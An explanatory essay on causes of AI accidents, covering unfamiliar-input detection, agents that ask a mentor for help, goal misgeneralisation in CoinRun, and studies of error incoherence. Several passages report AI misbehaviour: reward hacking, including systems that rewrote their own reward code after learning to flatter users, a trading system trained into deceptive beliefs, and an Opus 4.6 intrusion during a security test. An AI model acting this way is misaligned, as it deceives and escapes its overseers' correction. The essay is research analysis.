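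The detector misses 50 unfamiliar cases, and only 950 of its 50,900 alarms, or 1.9 per cent, are real. If a person takes one minute to check each alarm, they will spend more than 830 hours on false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to catch the same 950 cases with a false alarm rate of less than 0.1 per cent.

The confidence scores that Li and colleagues tested on ImageNet caught less than 40 per cent of unfamiliar images at the same false alarm rate. With that performance, the detector would miss more than 600 of the 1,000 unfamiliar cases, and less than 0.8 per cent of its alarms would be real.

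People who see that 98 out of 100 alarms are false may stop taking them seriously. Engineers may also weaken the system's response, as Uber's did when they programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking.

### Asking a mentor

An agent that asks for help can learn about a dangerous action without trying it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this is enough to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. At each step, the agent observes a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do.

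Let μ be the probability of getting through one step without a catastrophe. The probability of getting through all T steps is the product of the values of μ at each step, so small risks accumulate. If μ = 0.9999 at every step, the agent has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps. The agent never observes μ, only whether a catastrophe happened. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus the agent's own.

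They first proved that, in general, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own safe action. An answer in one region contains no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in every region where it has not asked.

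To avoid this, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They also assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between situations s and s′, and L limits how quickly the risk can change with distance. For example, if a doctor shows the agent how to treat a patient with a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, the same treatment should be nearly as safe for a patient with a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the distance has to be defined so that these two patients are far apart.

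A later version of the algorithm, from Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, works as follows at each step:

1. An ordinary learning method proposes an action, based on some of the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent looks for the most similar recorded situation in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar, and the mentor chose this same action.
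3. If that situation is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks and copies the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks for help at random steps so that the learning method keeps improving. Each wrong proposal the method makes adds a risk of catastrophe of at most L·ε, so M wrong proposals add at most about M·L·ε. With 100 wrong proposals and L·ε = 0.00001, this is 0.1 per cent. For longer runs, the agent uses a smaller ε, which shrinks faster than M grows, so the total added risk approaches zero.

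The 2025 paper also covers tasks in which actions have lasting consequences and the agent must earn reward. It proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the fraction of steps on which the agent asks for help approaches zero.

### How often the agent has to ask

The share of steps with a request approaches zero very slowly if a situation takes many numbers to describe. With n numbers, the limit on the total number of requests over T steps grows like

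T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constant factors, this gives the following:

| Numbers that describe a situation | Share of requests in a million steps | Steps needed for the share to fall to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so by this limit the agent would ask for help almost every time. The limit describes the worst case, and an agent whose situations are mostly alike could need much less help. Their agent begins with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could also reduce requests considerably.

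The guarantee depends on assumptions that bring back several earlier problems. The mentor's policy must be in the class of policies the agent can learn. If an agent can learn only straight lines and its mentor brakes according to v², the proof no longer limits the number of wrong proposals. The agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has, as the experiments with dogs and ink marks show. The algorithm also takes too much computation for practical use.

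Finally, the agent is only about as safe as its mentor, and it needs the mentor's answer before it acts. The Waymo car in Austin asked for help, but the remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

### Agents that ask or quit

In experiments from 2024, Trinh, Plaut and colleagues tested when an agent should ask for help in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. During training the coin was always by the right-hand wall, so the agent could not tell whether it should reach the coin or the wall. In new levels, where the coin could be elsewhere, the agent could ask for help from a mentor that had trained on such levels.

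Sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs were ineffective. A simpler rule, to ask for help if a level was taking a long time, worked better. The detectors may have failed because the new levels contained the same objects as the old ones in a different arrangement, so each picture looked familiar. But the simpler rule is only adequate when mistakes only waste time. A car that mistakes a frozen pond for a road could fall through the ice before the rule tells it to ask for help.

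In 2025, Bonagiri and colleagues tested letting language models quit a task instead of asking for help. The models tended to continue even in dangerous situations. When they were told in the prompt that they could quit, and should if they could not rule out harmful consequences, their safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while their helpfulness scores fell by only 0.03. Such an option might have prevented the intrusion by Opus 4.6, which could not quit its security test.

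### When help is missing or too slow

If nobody is available to help, an agent can switch to a fallback action known to be safe. For a robot arm, this may mean staying still. A car on a motorway has no such action, because a sudden stop can cause a collision.

Suppose the car makes an emergency stop at every alarm in the base-rate example, and each stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a collision. Suppose also that driving on has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one if the situation really is unfamiliar, and no risk otherwise. The 50,900 stops would cause about five collisions, while ignoring every alarm would cause about one. If a response removes the danger, it is worthwhile only if

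risk of the response < P(unfamiliar | alarm) × risk of carrying on

With these numbers, the response to an alarm must cause a collision less often than about once in 54,000 times. Slowing down gently might meet this condition when an emergency stop does not. If driving on in an unfamiliar situation had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a collision, ignoring the alarms would cause 95 collisions, and even the emergency stops would be justified.

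A gentle response, such as slowing down, can also give a person time to answer. If a remote assistant takes 10 seconds to respond, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 300 m while it waits and then needs another 63 m to stop, so it has to detect the problem 363 m ahead. If it brakes firmly to 10 m/s as soon as it asks for help, it needs only about 135 m in total. If its sensors reach only 100 m and it keeps a constant speed while it waits, it can't safely drive faster than about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h).

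## How do wrong models differ from other causes of accident?

A remedy for wrong models can completely fail to prevent accidents with other causes. A cleaning robot that asks for help whenever its model is unreliable might avoid putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, but it would still knock over a vase, because it can predict exactly what will happen and so has no reason to ask.

### Three questions

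The table compares wrong models with three other causes from the 2016 division and with goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, a system competently pursues an unintended goal that fitted its training data just as well as the intended one did.

| Cause and example | Would the harm remain with unlimited data and perfect beliefs? | Does the system act competently towards an unintended end? | Would it have chosen otherwise had it known the outcome? |
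|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect: breaks a vase while moving a box | Yes | No, it moves the box as intended | No |
| Reward hacking: disables its own vision so that it finds no mess | Yes | Yes | No |
| Costly oversight: throws away a napkin with a design on it | Only if "beliefs" leaves out the owner's wishes | Sometimes, if it learned to remove visible dirt instead of rubbish | Yes, if its objective includes the owner's approval |
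| Wrong model: puts a wet mop in an outlet | No | No | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation: runs past the coin it was trained to collect | No, if the training data are varied enough; yes, if only its beliefs about the world improve | Yes | No |

For goal misgeneralisation, the first question has two answers, depending on whether the improvement comes during or after training. More varied training data would have produced a different policy, but giving the finished policy perfect beliefs would only help it pursue the wrong goal more efficiently.

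### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, the video game Trinh, Plaut and colleagues used to test when agents should ask for help. Langosco, Koch and colleagues had earlier used the game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), also training agents with the coin always by the right-hand wall. The agents earned 10 points for the coin and none for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

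The objective was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much less likely to miss it. A maze game required more variety. The researchers placed its goal, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agents kept using the location as a guide until that region was quite large.

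Langosco and colleagues let the CoinRun agent pass through the wall to find out whether it was heading right or heading for the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

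An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the intended goal as a goal in itself. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting more keys led to more reward. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

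*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports an agent that did learn to go for the coin. The agent continued training on levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information for those levels. This remedy doesn't require anybody to label the new situations, but it requires access to them before the system goes into use.

### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent that misses the coin might just be bad at the game. To exclude this, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. By one, the agent pursues some reward R. By the other, it is a "device" that follows a fixed rule d without any goal:

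p_agent(τ) = Σ P(R) · P(τ | R)

p_device(τ) = Σ P(d) · P(τ | d)

The sums run over all rewards and all rules under consideration. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new situation and, on average, p_agent is larger than p_device. In a small grid world, this test put the probability of being an agent at 99.99 per cent for a policy that walked to where the goal used to be, and at about 7 per cent for a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed.

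*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term without reference to rewards, so the definition also covers language models. It adds the condition that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a better prompt or a little extra training would get it to do the task. The system's behaviour must also fit some other goal.

In one of their examples, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it learned to do by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, although it lost points and could observe the loss. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This was a failure of capability, and it did less damage, because an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1, while the agent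 that followed the wrong bot scored far below zero.

They also gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknown numbers each. In each example, the model asks for the unknown values and then answers. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher first asked "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

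### Is it a separate kind of failure?

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation is a natural category with its own causes and dangers. An agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an unskilled agent causes accidents through incompetence. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward hacking, which earns a high score on the stated objective, because the agent that runs past the coin scores poorly.

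One can argue from the same two papers that goal misgeneralisation is not a separate category. Shah, Varma and colleagues call it a strict subset of generalisation failures, and Langosco and colleagues trace the CoinRun result to underspecification, the same problem that made the 50 copies of ResNet-50 differ on pixelated images. Goal misgeneralisation differs from other generalisation failures in that an observer can describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal, though neither paper's definition requires the system to represent that goal internally.

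Such descriptions can be arbitrary. In another game from the 2022 paper, an agent collects apples for 1 point each and loses a point when a monster hits it, unless it has picked up a shield. One agent was trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and got fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. Shah, Varma and colleagues describe its goal as somewhere between always wanting shields and wanting them only when there are monsters. But an agent that wanted only apples, and wrongly expected more monsters, would also collect shields. Described that way, the agent has a wrong model, and learning that the monsters were gone would correct its behaviour.

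To decide between these descriptions, we would have to give the agent the missing information and see whether it changes course. The agent that followed the wrong bot received such information when its score fell, but kept following the bot. This favours the wrong-goal description, unless the agent had not learned what a falling score meant. The distinction matters little when choosing training data, because more varied data helps in either case. It matters more once the system is in use, because an agent with a wrong model should improve as it learns about the world, while an agent with a wrong goal might not.

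### Mistakes and misalignment

In Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to safety, Shah and colleagues instead classify a harmful output by what the system knew. The output is a mistake if the system did not know that it would lead to harm the developer did not intend, and misalignment if the system did know. They use "know" very broadly. A system knows the reason for a harmful output if the reason is intrinsic, meaning that it is present in the system or its training process and the system could in principle predict it. The system need not be able to put the reason into words; it is enough that engineers could detect it in the system's internal signals. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings, as when a system makes a normally harmless joke about death to a user who, unknown to the system, is at a funeral.

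This distinction divides what the 2016 paper calls faulty beliefs into mistakes and misalignment. A delivery robot that drives onto a frozen pond makes a mistake, because nothing in the robot or its training indicates that the ice is thin. The pneumonia networks that relied on recognising the hospital would probably count as misaligned, because the cause of their errors was present in their training data and detectable in the networks. Shah and colleagues themselves count a loan system that is biased against minorities as misaligned.

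They separate misalignment from mistakes in this way because the two need different remedies. An overseer who knew everything that a system knows, and rejected every output produced for a bad reason, would rule out misalignment. This would not prevent mistakes, since no inspection of the delivery robot could reveal that the ice is thin. For mistakes, they recommend making systems more capable, keeping them away from decisions with extreme stakes, passing each action through a separate safety check and introducing systems in stages.

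They consider severe harm much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, and leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper. They argue that defences strong enough to stop a deliberate attack should also stop an accident, with exceptions for military systems and for research that creates a dangerous technology before anybody understands the danger. By "severe" they mean harm to humanity as a whole, so the argument does not cover accidents on the scale of the crash in Tempe.

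### Systematic and incoherent errors

One can also ask whether a system fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the system's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the system always fails in the same way and 1 if its average answer is right.

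For example, suppose two systems each get 70 per cent on a test with four options per question. One gives the same answers every time, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other has a 70 per cent chance of being right on each question and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. With squared error, one of the measures in the study, its bias² is 0.12 and its variance is 0.48, so its error-incoherence is 0.48/0.60, or 80 per cent.

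The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Throughout, the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half were about as accurate as the shorter half, but considerably more incoherent.

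The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and slightly more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks made smaller errors, but their bias shrank faster than their variance. Averaging several answers reduced only the variance, as with ensembles of networks. A system that acts in the world can rarely do this, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

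Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), objects that the paper measures incoherence as a ratio, so a system that almost never fails could still be rated highly incoherent if its few errors are random. The post also argues that coherence stayed the same or rose with model size in most of the experiments. One of the paper's authors replied that the evidence on size is complex but the effect of length is extremely robust, and that the study examines what failures look like when they occur, not how often they occur. The authors accepted that parts of their summary were overstated and that "incoherence" was a confusing name, which the paper has since changed to "error-incoherence".

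The finding that longer attempts give more varied answers is also open to doubt. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* suggests that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can justify more. If so, the questions would produce this pattern whichever model answered them.

The main difficulty in comparing causes is that a biased system does not necessarily have a wrong goal. The car that can learn only straight lines predicts 28 m every time, so its error is pure bias, as is the error of a robot that breaks the vase every time. RobertM makes a similar point about the imitation experiment, where the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability. The study's tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the tasks' objectives were essentially correct, so the study contains little evidence about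 how systems fail when the objective is wrong.

### What the technical categories leave out

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the 2016 categories with real cases and found that the categories missed much of what went wrong. They discuss the Uber crash in Tempe under unsafe exploration because the company was testing on public roads to collect data. Uber's managers could check recordings of operators but rarely did. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system, but he relied on it too much and was not ready to act.

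Raji and Dobbe use their other cases to question the 2016 definition of an accident. In one, Netflix used its subscribers' viewing records in a competition to improve its recommendations, and subscribers sued over their privacy. The definition covers harm that the designer did not expect, so it does not fit cases where a company accepts a known risk to other people for its own benefit. Raji and Dobbe conclude that accident research should also cover engineering practice, start from real cases and give the people affected a say in what counts as safe.

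One of Raji and Dobbe's cases shows how much the category depends on who is classifying. A cancer centre in Texas invested $62 million in IBM's Watson, which based its treatment recommendations on guidelines and published studies because privacy laws kept it from using patient records. In 2018 a new drug changed the guidelines for lung cancer after a trial with 55 patients, four of whom had that disease. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Raji and Dobbe classify this as a problem of costly oversight, but it could equally be classified as a wrong model caused by too little data.

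They are right that a technical category rarely explains a whole accident, but four cases are too few to tell how often the technical part is the smaller one. They also overstate the Uber case by calling the company's safety culture the official cause, since the NTSB listed the company's failings only as contributing factors.

One can defend technical categories as a way to help engineers choose a remedy, not to assign blame. Shah and colleagues group risks by which countermeasures work, and they say that their areas of risk overlap, do not cover every risk and often occur together. In Tempe, better supervision might have saved the woman's life, but the software would still have discarded the record of her movement each time it reclassified her, and somebody had to find that fault to correct it. This defence does not apply to the Netflix case, where no change to the recommendation software's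 beliefs or goals would have protected the subscribers. Shah and colleagues have a category for harms that arise from incentives and institutions, but they leave it out of their paper's scope.

### How the causes combine

A wrong model of people can lead engineers to choose a wrong objective, and a wrong objective can lead a system to a false belief. Shah and colleagues imagine a trading system that earns reward for profits and loses reward when it is caught trading on inside information. Training might then select a system that believes its trades are legitimate. With true beliefs the system might stop making those trades, so the case could pass the perfect-beliefs test, but the same training would bring the false belief back.

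Reward hacking can also spread by misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which systems that had learned minor tricks, such as telling users what they want to hear, occasionally later altered the code that computed their own reward. They most fear a combination of a flawed objective that rewards deception, a misgeneralised goal that extends far into the future, and enough planning ability to pursue it. They think that systems will very likely gain this planning ability and that flawed objectives are common. They are least sure about misgeneralised long-term goals, which nobody had observed when they wrote.

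### What greater capability changes

Better prediction usually earns more reward, so ordinary training and commercial pressure tend to reduce errors in what a system believes. They do not reduce errors in the objective, because a system earns more reward by exploiting a flawed objective more effectively. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the system departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. They expect the second part to come to dominate as systems improve if the objective is badly specified.

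Suppose false beliefs cause 8 accidents a year and a wrong objective causes 2, and each new generation of the system halves the number caused by false beliefs. After three generations, false beliefs cause 1 accident a year and the wrong objective still causes 2. The total has fallen from 10 to 3, but the share due to the objective has risen from 20 to 67 per cent. In practice, the share could be higher, because a more capable system may find new ways to exploit the objective.

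Errors of belief need not fall steadily as a system becomes more capable either, because a more capable system can bring about situations it has never met. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent that received reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down almost every tree and then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where the trees could not grow back once all were gone, it cut them all down and so never had the chance to learn this.
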